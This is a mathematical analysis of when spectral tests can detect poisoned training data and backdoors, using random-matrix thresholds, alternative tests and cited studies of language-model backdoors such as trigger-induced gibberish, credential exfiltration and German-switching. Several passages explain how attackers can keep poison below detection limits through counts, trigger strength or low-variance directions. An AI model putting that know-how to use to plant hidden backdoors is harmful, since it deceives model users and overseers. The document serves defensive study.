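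Since the labels have variance ε(1−ε), the squares of the n centred labels sum to nε(1−ε). Dividing by √n gives the signal a strength of ‖Δ‖√(ε(1−ε)), whose square is the spike ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² found earlier from the covariance. In the bird class, the centred labels are 10/11 for the 500 airplanes and −1/11 for the 5,000 birds. Subtracting the sample mean also changes the noise slightly, but if the noise is Gaussian, the effect is the same as losing one of the n data points.

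The top eigenvalue of a large poisoned sample therefore separates from the noise if and only if

**ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² > σ²√(d/n).**

Several papers obtain the same condition in related settings. *Almost sure localization of the eigenvalues in a Gaussian information plus noise model* (Loubaton and Vallet, 2010) studies antenna arrays that receive a few unknown signals through complex Gaussian noise. The direction of a transmitter corresponds to Δ and its signal over time to the labels. Both are fixed in the model, and the threshold for the squared signal strength is σ²√γ. *Information-theoretic bounds and phase transitions in clustering, sparse PCA, and submatrix localization* (Banks, Moore and colleagues, 2016) covers two Gaussian groups of equal size. In the present notation, its condition for σ = 1 is ‖Δ‖²/4 > √γ, which is the general formula with ε = 1/2. *Asymptotic Gaussian Fluctuations of Eigenvectors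 in Spectral Clustering* (Lebeau, Chatelain and Couillet, 2024) covers any fixed number of groups. The data there are a matrix of group means times a matrix of labels, plus noise, and the threshold is the same for each resulting signal.

The transfer depends on some assumptions about the data:

- **Equal noise in all directions.** Clean and poisoned points share the noise variance σ² in every direction. Unequal clean variances change both the edge and the threshold.
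- **Well-behaved noise.** The derivation uses Gaussian noise. Lebeau and colleagues note that the limits extend to other distributions if their moments are under control, and that noise with dependent entries often behaves similarly.
- **Noise unrelated to the labels and to Δ.** Real representations come from a network that has trained on the poisoned data, so this can hold only approximately. It also fails if the attacker chooses images to poison according to where their representations lie.
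- **Large d and n.** The formula describes a limit, and a finite dataset has no perfectly sharp transition.

Lebeau and colleagues also assume that every group keeps a fixed share of the data as n grows. That would exclude an attack with a constant number of poisons in a growing dataset, such as the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues. The top eigenvalue doesn't require this assumption when the noise is Gaussian, because Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi allow any fixed signal if rotating the noise leaves its distribution unchanged. The labels then affect the top eigenvalue only through the size of the spike. With a constant number of poisons, the spike will still shrink as the dataset grows unless the separation increases.

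The next table applies the formulas to a class of 5,500 points, 500 of them poisoned, assuming representations with d = 1,000 coordinates and σ = 1. The threshold is √(1,000/5,500) ≈ 0.43, which corresponds to a separation of 2.27.

| Separation ‖Δ‖ | Spike s | Top eigenvalue, infinite sample | Top eigenvalue, predicted for this sample | cos²θ between top eigenvector and Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
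| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.03 | – |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 2.03 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 1.74 | 2.17 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 1.32 | 2.32 | 2.64 | 0.79 |
| 8.12 | 5.45 | 6.45 | 6.67 | 0.96 |

With a separation of 2, the poison adds 33% to the variance along Δ. This increase would be visible in the top eigenvalue of an infinite sample, but in this sample the predicted top eigenvalue is the same as for clean data.

The last column shows how well the top eigenvector recovers the direction of the poison. Above the threshold, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's result gives

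cos²θ = (1 − γ/s²)/(1 + γ/s),

and below it the limit is zero. (The 2026 preprint of *Mathematics of Data Science* has γ/s² in the denominator as well, which disagrees with this result and appears to be a misprint.) The eigenvector therefore starts to carry information at the same point as the eigenvalue, but gains it faster. At a separation of 3, the top eigenvalue is only 7% above the edge, while the eigenvector already has a squared cosine of 0.54 with Δ.

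### How closely finite samples follow the limits

Baik and Silverstein compared their limits with simulated data whose true covariance had eigenvalues of 4, 3 and 0.1, with all the others equal to 1. In noise units, the two large eigenvalues are spikes of 3 and 2. The simulations used Gaussian entries and, to test a distribution far from Gaussian, entries that were either −1 or 1.

| Dimension and sample size | Eigenvalue | Predicted | Gaussian entries | ±1 entries |
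|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1,000, n = 2,000 | largest | 4.667 | 4.591 | 4.666 |
| | second | 3.750 | 3.784 | 3.757 |
| d = 100, n = 200 | largest | 4.667 | 4.662 | 4.708 |
| | second | 3.750 | 3.554 | 3.623 |
| d = 2,000, n = 1,000 | largest | 6.667 | 6.401 | 6.725 |
| | second | 6.000 | 5.852 | 6.011 |

Every observed value is within about 5% of the prediction, even with only 100 dimensions. The true eigenvalues, 4 and 3, are much worse predictions, especially in the last case, where every observed value is above 5.8. Changing the distribution of the entries made little difference.

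The largest gap in the first row, between an observed 4.591 and a limit of 4.667, is also within normal sampling variation. Sakuma and Valeau quote a formula for the fluctuation of an outlying eigenvalue in Gaussian data. Here it gives a standard deviation of 0.12, so the observed value is about 0.6 standard deviations below the limit.

These simulations test the predicted position of an eigenvalue clearly separated from the noise. They provide little evidence about the threshold, because the spikes of 3 and 2 are far above the thresholds of 0.71 and 1.41. Their data also came from a spiked covariance rather than a mixture. The two simulations by Bandeira and colleagues test the threshold more directly, with spikes of 0.5 and 1.5 on either side of 0.71, but these values are too far apart to locate it precisely.

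### Why the guarantee of Tran and colleagues asks for more

For ε = 1/11, Tran and colleagues' condition, ‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε, requires a separation of at least 8.12 standard deviations (the last row of the first table). The BBP threshold in that example is 2.27 standard deviations. For small ε, both conditions require ‖Δ‖² to grow like 1/ε, so they differ mainly in the constant, which is 6 in Tran and colleagues' condition and roughly √(d/n), or 0.43 in this example, in the BBP threshold.

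Part of the difference comes from the goal of identifying the poisoned points, not just detecting that they are present. Tran and colleagues call two groups *ε-spectrally separable* if there is some distance t from the overall mean, measured along the top eigenvector, such that less than a fraction ε of the clean points lie farther out than t and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned points lie closer in.

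The rest comes from the proof, which has to work for any two distributions whose variance is at most σ² in every direction. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a fraction σ²/t² of a group can lie farther than t from the group's mean. This fraction falls to ε when t = σ/√ε. Each group needs that margin, so the means must be about 2σ/√ε apart along the top eigenvector, a squared distance of 4σ²/ε. The eigenvector may also be tilted away from Δ. By the earlier bound, cos²θ could be as low as 2/3, and dividing 4 by 2/3 gives 6.

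Chebyshev's inequality is very loose for Gaussian groups. If both groups are Gaussian with variance σ² in every direction and ε = 1/11, they meet the paper's definition of separability once they are about 3.4 standard deviations apart, provided the direction of Δ is known exactly. Most of the gap between 8.12 and 2.27 in this example therefore arises because the proof is not specific to Gaussians. The rest, from 3.4 down to 2.27, arises because detecting a group is easier than identifying its members.

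The condition of Tran and colleagues is not always stricter than the BBP threshold. In noise units it amounts to s ≥ 6(1−ε), which does not depend on d or n because the theorem uses the true covariance matrix. The BBP threshold grows with √(d/n) and exceeds this value when d > 36(1−ε)²n, or about 30n for ε = 1/11. If 10 of 110 points are poisoned and each point has 4,096 coordinates, the BBP threshold is 6.1. A spike of 5.5 would satisfy the theorem's condition, but the top eigenvector of the sample covariance would be almost unrelated to Δ. Tran and colleagues say their guarantee carries over to finite samples, but that version needs enough data to estimate the covariance well.

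## Trading off poison rate, separation, dimension and sample size

The threshold condition, ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² > σ²√(d/n), can be written as a single ratio of the spike to the threshold:

R = ε(1−ε) · (‖Δ‖²/σ²) · √(n/d).

In a large sample, the poison raises the top eigenvalue above the noise eigenvalues when R is above 1. R grows with the square of the separation and in proportion to the poison fraction ε when ε is small. It grows only with the square root of the sample size and falls with the square root of the dimension.

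### Solving for each quantity

Setting R = 1 gives a quadratic equation in ε. Its smaller root is the smallest visible poison fraction:

ε = ½(1 − √(1 − 4σ²√γ/‖Δ‖²)).

In the "bird" class, with n = 5,500 and d = 1,000, the smallest visible fraction ε is 2.7%, or about 151 images, at a separation of four standard deviations. At two standard deviations, it is 12%, or about 667 images. When ε is small, it is approximately σ²√γ/‖Δ‖², so doubling the separation cuts it to about a quarter.

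The larger root is one minus the smaller, and above it the spike disappears again because the clean points have become the rare group. If ‖Δ‖² ≤ 4σ²√γ, no poison fraction is visible, because ε(1−ε) is at most 1/4, the value it reaches for an equal mixture of clean and poisoned points. In the bird class, this applies to separations of 1.3 standard deviations or less.

The other three solutions are simpler. With s for the spike in noise units, as before:

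- the separation must exceed σ(d/n)^(1/4)/√(ε(1−ε));
- the sample size must exceed d/s²;
- the dimension must be below ns².

A spike of 0.1 therefore needs more than 100 points per dimension, while a spike of 2 needs only one point for every four dimensions.

Halving a small poison fraction halves the spike. To keep the poisoned group detectable, a defender then needs either four times as much data at the new fraction or a separation √2 times as large. With d = 4,096 and n = 5,000, going from 1% poison to 0.5% raises the required separation from 9.6 to 13.5 standard deviations. Increasing n to 20,000 lowers it to 9.5. The larger dataset contains 100 poisoned points, compared with 50 at 1% poison and n = 5,000, so this calculation does not apply when only clean data is added.

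### A fixed number of poisons

For an attacker who plants k poisoned points, k is a more natural quantity than ε. Multiplying both sides of the condition by n and ignoring the factor 1−ε, which is close to 1 for rare poison, gives

**k‖Δ‖² > σ²√(dn).**

With k fixed, a larger sample now makes the poison harder to detect. The reason is easiest to see in sums of squares, which are n times the variances. Along any fixed direction, clean data have a sum of about nσ². In the direction where noise happens to be largest, the sum is σ²(√n + √d)² = σ²(n + 2√(dn) + d). The excess over nσ² grows with n, while the poison's contribution stays at about k‖Δ‖². The required separation therefore grows as n^(1/4).

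The factor 1−ε matters when the poison is common. If a set starts out almost entirely poisoned, adding clean points at first makes the poison easier to see, because the covariance has a spike only when both groups are present. For fixed k, R is largest when the poison makes up one third of the data, and adding more clean points beyond that makes the poison harder to see.

The next table gives the smallest visible separation for σ = 1 and d = 4,096, the width of the internal representations in language models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

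| Sample size n | Poison count k | Poison fraction ε | Required ‖Δ‖ | Share of noise length √d = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 250 | 5% | 4.4 | 7% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 1% | 9.6 | 15% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.1% | 30 | 47% |
| 1,000,000 | 250 | 0.025% | 16 | 25% |
| 100,000,000 | 250 | 0.00025% | 51 | 79% |

These are minimum values. If a test requires the predicted top eigenvalue to lie 5% above the noise edge, the separations in the first three rows rise by about a quarter.

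The last column compares the shift with the typical distance of a clean point from its mean, √d = 64. At 5% poison, the top eigenvalue can reveal a shift that is small compared with this distance, but with 250 poisons among 100 million points, the shift must exceed three-quarters of it. A shift of 51 would also lengthen a typical vector from 64 to about 82, while the lengths of clean vectors vary by only about 0.7, so for very small k other tests can detect the poison better than the top eigenvalue.

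The same formula gives the number of poisons an attacker can hide. At a separation of 16, this number is about 250 in a million points and 2,500 in 100 million.

### How many poisons an attack needs

Attackers benefit from this only if the number of poisoned examples they need grows more slowly than √n. The strongest evidence comes from Souly and colleagues, who trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents each. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger and several hundred random tokens, to train the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. Although the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, 250 poisoned documents were enough for every model, while 100 were too few for any of them.

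Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, gave similar results. When Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German after a trigger, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In their fitted curve, the required number grows roughly as log log n, so it barely increases with dataset size.

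Applying the formula to the pretraining runs requires guessing several inputs. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If clean documents were equally long, the 600-million-parameter model saw about 7 million documents and the 13-billion-parameter model about 155 million. With one 4,096-dimensional representation per document and equal noise in all directions, 250 poisons would need a separation of about 26 standard deviations in the smaller dataset and 56 in the larger to reach the detection threshold. These figures are only illustrative, because the experiments recorded whether the attack worked but did not measure how far apart clean and poisoned documents lay in any layer. The poisoned documents end in hundreds of random tokens, so they might be very far from ordinary text.

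The figure of 250 also depends on the attack. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model to send the user's credentials to an attacker once the system date reached 2026. In 161 runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, however many clean ones there were, and success became common only from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the dataset. But 1,000 poisoned examples among 3,181 clean ones, the largest clean set they used, would be visible at a separation of only 2.3 standard deviations if d = 4,096. A backdoor that needs more poisoned examples can therefore be much easier to see, at least in a small fine-tuning set.

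The number of poisoned examples required also depends on the training procedure. In one set of runs by Souly and colleagues, it rose from 20 to 90 as they lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Later training can also weaken the attack. In the models poisoned to switch to German, training on about 100 examples of correct behaviour brought the attack's success rate below 30%.

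Clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned the original model, without those instructions, on 5,000 of these lists, which contain no German words, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, it answered Michael in German 72% of the time. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the poisoned lists leave it ambiguous whether German goes with the name or the task, because the two always occur together, and that the clean lists resolve this by including the task without the name.

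For 5,000 poisons and d = 4,096, the smallest visible separation is about 1.5 with 10,000 clean points and 2.1 with 100,000. The extra clean data can therefore make the poison somewhat harder to detect while strengthening the attack. This calculation holds ‖Δ‖ fixed, but a model that responds more strongly to the name may also place the two groups farther apart.

Dilution has limits. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B still needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the backdoor, and the separation required for detection would then be 6.4. The backdoor weakened again when the poisoned fraction was so low that a training batch contained less than one poisoned example on average. The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned data. When general instructions replaced the number lists as clean data, the model gave no German answers.

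### How strong the attacker's trigger has to be

An attacker who uses fewer poisons may have to make each one more distinctive, which could make them easier to detect. Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculate this trade-off for a simple classifier in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* Their data consist of two Gaussian classes. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts it by a trigger of length α and relabels it as the other class.

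If the classifier is linear, the poison tilts its weights towards the trigger by an amount proportional to πα. The trigger shifts a test input by α in the same direction, so the attack's effect on the output is proportional to πα², the same combination as in the spike. With a hundredth as many poisons, the trigger must therefore be ten times as strong for the same effect.

Seddik and Seddik then add one quadratic feature, the square of the input's projection onto a direction that matches the trigger. The poison gives this feature a weight proportional to πα², and the feature's response to the trigger is proportional to α². The effect is now proportional to πα⁴, so an attacker with a hundredth as many poisoned examples needs a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong for the same effect. Both predictions held closely in simulations based on three image datasets, with π between 1% and 36%.

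With a fixed number of poisons, π is proportional to 1/n, and the trigger size at which poison becomes visible grows as n^(1/4). The linear classifier needs a trigger that grows faster, as √n, so larger datasets would eventually expose the attack. With the quadratic feature, the required trigger also grows as n^(1/4). If the spectral test is run on the same data, R then stays constant, and adding clean data doesn't change whether the test detects an attack whose trigger grows at this rate.

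Seddik and Seddik present this as a theoretical counterpart to the near-constant poison count, but it explains only part of that finding. Learning features makes rare poison more effective in their model. At a fixed trigger strength, however, their formula still requires a fixed poison fraction, so the count would grow in proportion to n. Souly and colleagues used the same kind of poisoned document at every scale in their pretraining experiments, so something else must account for the near-constant count.

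A stronger trigger does not always help the attacker. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) varied the trigger's strength in the training data while keeping it fixed at test time, as when an attacker can only put a small sticker on a real sign. As the training trigger got stronger, attack success rose to a peak and then fell, both in their theory of linear classifiers and in a ResNet-18 image network with 5% poison. A very strong training trigger lets the model fit the poisoned examples with only a small weight on the trigger direction, and that weight has little effect when the test trigger is weaker.

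The most effective trigger strength is also fairly visible. For rare poison, equal noise in all directions and squared-error training, the formula of Flynn and colleagues implies that a trigger of this strength produces a spike of at least about one noise unit. This is above the BBP threshold whenever there are more points than dimensions. To stay hidden in such data, an attacker would have to use a weaker, less effective trigger.

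The attacker can also choose the direction. Flynn and colleagues find that triggers do most damage along directions in which the clean data vary least. As the earlier example with unequal variances showed, the top eigenvalue can miss such triggers. (The formulas of Seddik and Seddik agree that low-variance directions are cheapest for the attacker, although their text states the reverse.)

### Searching a smaller part of the data

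A defender can raise R by discarding clean points. If a share f of the data contains all the poison, testing only that share leaves k unchanged and reduces n to fn, so R rises by a factor of 1/√f when the poison is rare. With ten equal classes and all the poison under one label, R rises by a factor of √10 ≈ 3.2, and the required separation falls by a factor of about 1.8.

In the CIFAR-10 example, 500 poisoned airplanes among all 50,500 training images would need a separation of 3.8 if d = 1,000, but only 2.3 within the bird class. The reduction is slightly smaller than the rule predicts because the poison is less rare within the class. Splitting by class also removes the differences between class means, which produce large spikes in the pooled data.

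Without labels, a defender might split the data by source, topic or date. In the illustration with 155 million documents, finding a thousandth of the corpus that contains all the poison would lower the required separation from 56 to 10. But an attacker can spread the poison over many sources. Selecting a share f of the data that contains a share g of the poison multiplies R by g/√f. A filter that keeps 10% of the data therefore helps only if it keeps more than about 32% of the poison. A random tenth of the data keeps only about 10% of the poison and reduces R by a factor of 3.2, so subsampling to save computation makes the poison harder to detect.

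Some experiments make the poison easier to find than it would be for a real defender. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026), a study of backdoors in neural networks that process timed pulses, tests detection on all 592 poisoned samples but at most 3,000 clean ones from the target class. Poison makes up 16.5% of this pool, although the attack's stated rate is 10%. If the 592 samples were a tenth of the original class, the smaller pool raises R by about 19%. A defender would already have to know which samples were clean to select this pool. *Temporal Poisoning* reports the difference between the two rates and computes its detection rates from the pool's actual fraction.

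### Reducing the dimension

Compressing the representations with a random projection makes detection harder, even though the threshold falls with fewer coordinates. A projection that keeps m of d dimensions retains on average a share m/d of ‖Δ‖² and leaves the noise variance in each remaining direction unchanged. This multiplies the spike by m/d and the threshold by √(m/d), so R is multiplied by √(m/d).

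Yang, Liu and colleagues (2020) derive this loss of signal in *How to reduce dimension with PCA and random projections?* for projections that combine data points instead of coordinates. A random rotation spreads a fixed vector's squared length evenly over its n coordinates on average, so keeping r of them keeps about r/n of the squared length. The same argument applies to Δ when the projection acts on the representation.

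A projection that is known to contain Δ instead raises R by a factor of √(d/m), because it preserves the whole spike while lowering the threshold. For 250 poisons among 5,000 points, reducing 4,096 dimensions to 256 raises the required separation from 4.4 to 8.7 if the projection is random, but lowers it to 2.2 if the projection contains Δ. A projection that keeps a share q of ‖Δ‖² multiplies R by q√(d/m), so reducing 4,096 dimensions to 256 helps only if the projection keeps more than a quarter of ‖Δ‖².

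The information about Δ has to come from a source independent of the noise in the sample under test. Projecting the data onto their own top 256 principal components, for example, leaves the top eigenvalue unchanged. These are the directions in which the sample varies most, so they retain the largest chance fluctuations along with any poison. Comparing that eigenvalue with the lower noise edge for 256 random dimensions would produce a false alarm on clean data. A defender could learn the directions from one half of the data and test the other half, but each half has fewer points, and the first must contain enough signal to reveal something about Δ.

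Without such information, reducing the dimension cannot make a weak spike detectable in Gaussian data. *Sparse PCA* (2024) cites a proof that no test can reliably detect a spike below the BBP threshold if its direction is uniformly random. The proof applies to Gaussian data with a spiked covariance. A small poisoned group gives the data a different distribution along Δ, so other tests may still detect it.

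Choosing a layer involves the same trade-off. For a given dataset, R is proportional to ‖Δ‖²/√d, with ‖Δ‖ measured in noise standard deviations. A layer with four times as many coordinates is better for detection only if its squared separation is more than twice as large. Joining two equally wide layers with independent noise raises R by a factor of √2 if both separate the groups equally well, but lowers it by the same factor if one of them does not separate the groups.

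## What other tests can see below the threshold

Below the BBP threshold, the top eigenvalue of a large poisoned sample has the same limit as that of a clean one, so a test based only on that eigenvalue fails. A defender could instead use the remaining eigenvalues, the mean, the lengths of the vectors or the way the points group together, and each of these can reveal some poison that the top eigenvalue misses.

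### Using all the eigenvalues

Onatski, Moreira and Hallin (2013), in *Asymptotic Power of Sphericity Tests for High-Dimensional Data*, worked out how well a test using all the sample eigenvalues can distinguish pure noise from Gaussian data with one spike in an unknown direction. They consider it "overly pessimistic" to say, as earlier papers had, that eigenvalues cannot reliably reveal a signal below the threshold.

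Below the threshold, tests based on the top eigenvalue fail completely, because that eigenvalue's random fluctuations around the noise edge have the same limiting distribution with and without the spike. A test that flags 5% of clean datasets therefore also flags 5% of spiked ones.

A likelihood-ratio test does better. It compares how probable the observed eigenvalues are with a spike of size s and without one. If the defender knows σ², this ratio depends in large samples on the sum of ln(z − λⱼ) over all d eigenvalues λⱼ, where

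z = σ²(1+s)(1+γ/s).

Above the threshold, the separate top eigenvalue would be at z. Below it, no eigenvalue is at z, but the spike still moves the noise eigenvalues very slightly towards z, making the sum a little smaller than in clean data.

The gain depends only on R, the ratio of the spike to the threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best possible eigenvalue test with known σ² detects the spike with probability

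P(Z > 1.645 − √(−½ ln(1−R²))),

where Z is standard normal. The next table gives this probability and three others from the formulas of Onatski and colleagues.

| R | Top eigenvalue | Best eigenvalue test, σ² known | Best eigenvalue test, σ² unknown | John's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 10% | 7% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 18% | 11% | 9% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 29% | 21% | 12% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 40% | 33% | 12% |

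The "best" columns are for a defender who knows which spike size to look for. In simulations, a likelihood-ratio test that tried all sizes did nearly as well.

John's test, from 1971, adds up the squared differences between the sample covariance matrix and one with equal variance in all directions. In noise units, the spike adds s² to this sum, while noise makes it fluctuate by about 2γ. The spike therefore shifts the sum by s²/(2γ) = R²/2 standard deviations. Below the threshold, this shift never exceeds half a standard deviation.

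More data cannot turn these hints into near-certainty if R stays fixed. Onatski and colleagues prove that below the threshold the eigenvalue distributions with and without the spike are *contiguous*, meaning that any event whose probability shrinks to zero under one distribution does so under the other too. So if a test's probability of raising an alarm shrinks to zero on clean data, it also shrinks to zero on spiked data. Above the threshold contiguity fails, and the rates of false alarms and missed spikes can both shrink to zero as the dataset grows.

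In the "bird" class of 5,500 images with d = 1,000, R is 0.78 if the 500 poisoned airplanes lie two standard deviations from the birds. The best eigenvalue test would then flag the class about 17% of the time. This figure is only a guide, because Onatski and colleagues assume a single bell curve along the spike, but a poisoned class has two.

That difference also gives other tests information they can use. Eigenvalues don't change when the data points are replaced with combinations of one another that amount to a rotation. In Gaussian spiked data, this loses no information. In a poisoned set, however, only k particular points carry the shift, and the eigenvalues discard this pattern.

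### Comparing the mean with a trusted one

The conditions for the next two tests are order-of-magnitude calculations for the two-group model with equal noise in all directions, not theorems.

Suppose the defender knows the clean mean μ. The sample mean lies at μ + εΔ, plus noise with variance σ²/n in each direction. Its squared distance from μ is therefore ε²‖Δ‖² + dσ²/n on average, and noise makes this distance fluctuate by about σ²√(2d)/n. The poison shows when the first term is well above the fluctuation:

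nε²‖Δ‖² ≫ σ²√(2d).

In terms of the poison count k, the left side is k²‖Δ‖²/n. The count is squared because all the poisoned points shift the mean in the same direction. The spectral condition, k‖Δ‖² > σ²√(dn), is only linear in k, so the mean test can detect a smaller separation than the spectral test once k exceeds about √(2n).

For the bird class, √(2n) is 105, well below the number of poisons, 500. At a separation of two standard deviations, the best eigenvalue test would usually miss the poison, but the squared movement of the mean is four times its random fluctuation. If we require a ratio of only three, a separation of 1.7 is enough, compared with 2.3 for the BBP threshold. Someone who knows where the clean mean should be can therefore detect some poison below the threshold quite easily.

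The difficulty is knowing μ precisely enough. If the defender estimates it from n₀ trusted examples, the noise variance in the comparison rises from σ²/n to σ²(1/n + 1/n₀). With 5,000 trusted bird photographs, as many as the class contains, the separation needed for a margin of three rises from 1.7 to 2.5, which eliminates the advantage over the spectral test. With 500, the required separation is about 6. The trusted photographs must also come from the same source as the suspect ones, since any other difference between the two sets also shifts the mean.

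The test also weakens quickly as clean data are added. For a fixed number of poisoned points, the separation it requires grows as √n, compared with n^(1/4) for the top eigenvalue.

### Looking for unusually long vectors

A defender can also check the points one at a time. The squared distance of a clean point from the mean is dσ² on average, with a standard deviation of σ²√(2d). Among n clean points, the largest squared distance exceeds the average by about √(2 log n) standard deviations, or 2σ²√(d log n), where log is the natural logarithm. The shift adds ‖Δ‖² to the average squared distance of a poisoned point. A typical poisoned point therefore lies farther out than every clean one when

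‖Δ‖² > 2σ²√(d log n).

The separation this test requires does not depend on the poison fraction, so a single poisoned point is as visible as a thousand. It also hardly changes as the dataset grows. This test needs less separation than the top eigenvalue does when the number of poisoned points, k, is below about √n/(2√(log n)).

The next table gives the smallest visible values of ‖Δ‖²/σ² for the three tests, with 250 poisons and d = 4,096. For the mean test, these are the values at which the signal equals one standard deviation of the noise, so a reliable test would need about three times as much.

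| Test | n = 5,000 | n = 1,000,000 | n = 100,000,000 | What the defender must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7 | 1,448 | 145,000 | the clean mean and the noise variance |
| Top eigenvalue | 19 | 256 | 2,560 | the noise edge |
| Longest vectors | 374 | 476 | 549 | how much the lengths of clean vectors vary |

With a million points, the spectral test requires a separation of 16 standard deviations to detect the poisoned group, while the length test, which searches for long vectors, requires 22. With 100 million points, the spectral test requires 51 and the length test 23. If an attacker keeps the number of poisoned points fixed as the dataset grows, the length test eventually becomes the better one.

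With a million points and a known clean mean, the top eigenvalue is the most sensitive of the three tests only when between about 135 and 1,400 points are poisoned. If the clean mean is unknown, this range has no upper limit.

The length test becomes more sensitive if it counts long vectors instead of looking for one that is longer than all the others. At a separation of 16 in the million-point example, about 49 clean points and 34 poisoned ones have squared lengths more than four standard deviations above the average. The clean count varies by about 7 by chance, so the extra 34 are easy to detect, even though the top eigenvalue is only starting to separate from the noise at this separation. Donoho and Jin's example pools weak evidence in the same way.

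However, the count is very sensitive to the assumed distribution. If the squared lengths of clean vectors vary by only 5% more than the defender assumes, about 100 clean points will pass the cutoff, and a clean dataset will look poisoned. Real representations can vary in length far more than equal Gaussian noise would, and lengths separated the groups poorly in Tran and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments.

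### Keeping only the pairs that lie far apart

A test can also combine lengths with covariance. *Kernelised Covariance Matrices, Dimension Reduction and Imbalanced Spectral Clustering* (Dong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that the covariance matrix is half the average of (xᵢ − xⱼ)(xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ over all pairs of points. If one group dominates, nearly all pairs lie inside it and contribute only noise. The method drops every pair whose squared distance is below 2σ²d + ‖Δ‖²/2, which is halfway between the typical values for pairs within a group and pairs across groups. It then looks for the main directions of the remaining differences.

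The method works once the separation exceeds roughly σd^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors. The length test has the same scale for the same reason. The shift raises the squared distance between two points from different groups by ‖Δ‖², while noise makes it fluctuate by an amount proportional to σ²√d. If the separation is much smaller than σd^(1/4), the cutoff sorts pairs no better than chance. The method also needs σ² and a lower bound on the separation.

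Dong and colleagues study recovery, which means assigning points to groups, rather than detection. They compare their condition with known guarantees for principal component analysis (PCA) followed by k-means. PCA projects the data onto the top eigenvectors, and k-means then divides the points into groups to minimise their squared distances from the group centres. For a small group of m points, the guarantees require a separation proportional to σ√(n/m). In simulations with 4,096 points in 128 dimensions, the new method matched PCA when the groups were equal and worked at smaller separations than PCA did when they were not.

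This comparison makes the top eigenvector look weaker than it is. With 32 points in the smaller group, √(n/m) is 11.3, but the BBP threshold corresponds to a separation of 4.8. Much of the difference comes from k-means. Until the separation reaches about 9, k-means reduces its squared error more by cutting the large group in half than by splitting off the small one. The eigenvector may therefore point in roughly the right direction while the clustering step fails. In the paper's example, where m and d are both proportional to √n, the separation condition and the BBP threshold both grow as n^(1/8).

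### Searching every possible group

A rough calculation shows that a defender with unlimited computing time could detect rare poison far below the spectral threshold, even without a clean mean.

Pick any k of the n points and measure how far their average lies from the overall mean. Multiplied by k, the squared distance is about dσ² for k clean points and about dσ² + k‖Δ‖² for the k poisoned ones, if poison is rare. The defender doesn't know which k points to pick and has to try all N possible groups. Some clean groups will then lie far out by chance, but a standard bound limits how far. With high probability, the largest value among N clean groups is below about σ²(d + 2√(d log N) + 2 log N). The poisoned group exceeds this when

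k‖Δ‖² > σ²(2√(d log N) + 2 log N).

For 250 poisons among a million points with d = 4,096, searching every group of 250 points requires a separation of 6.6 standard deviations to detect the poison, compared with 16 for the top eigenvalue. Among 100 million points, the search requires 7.6 and the top eigenvalue requires 51. Rare poison can therefore be detectable in principle below the BBP threshold, but the search is impossible in practice because a million points contain about 10^1007 groups of 250.

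When poison is more common, the search does no better than the top eigenvalue. In the bird class, where 500 of the 5,500 points are poisoned, the same calculation gives a required separation of 3.6, well above the BBP threshold of 2.3. This crude bound doesn't prove that every other test would fail there.

### How unequal the groups must be

When the two groups are equally large, no method below the spectral threshold can reliably detect the split or recover the signal better than chance. Banks, Moore and colleagues prove this for Gaussian noise and a shift in a random direction.

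With many groups of equal size, the detection limit drops below the spectral threshold. This holds for 26 or more groups when there are as many points as dimensions, according to a bound for exhaustive search.

For recovery, Lesieur, De Bacco and colleagues (2016), in *Phase transitions and optimal algorithms in high-dimensional Gaussian mixture clustering*, located this change more precisely, using methods from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous. With r equal groups, they found a gap between what is possible in principle and what known fast algorithms achieve when

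r > 4 + 2√(n/d).

In this gap, called the hard phase, the data contain enough information to group the points better than chance, but no known fast algorithm can do so. With two points per dimension, the gap first appears at seven groups.

A poisoned dataset usually has one large group and one small one. The closest result for groups of unequal size concerns networks. *Recovering asymmetric communities in the stochastic block model* (Caltagirone, Lelarge and Miolane, 2016) studies random networks with two communities, where the chance of a link between two nodes depends on which communities they belong to. Nodes in both communities have the same average number of links, so counting a node's links doesn't help identify its community.

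If the smaller community holds more than ½ − 1/(2√3), or about 21%, of the nodes, no method can recover the communities better than chance below the spectral threshold. For smaller shares, their proof excludes recovery only below a lower curve. At a share of 5%, this curve lies at 0.58 of the threshold value. Between the curve and the threshold, recovery is possible for at least some values. Caltagirone and colleagues obtained the figure of 21% from a series expansion and checked the behaviour around it numerically, without a complete proof. (Their text has the sign of one inequality reversed, but the share itself is right.)

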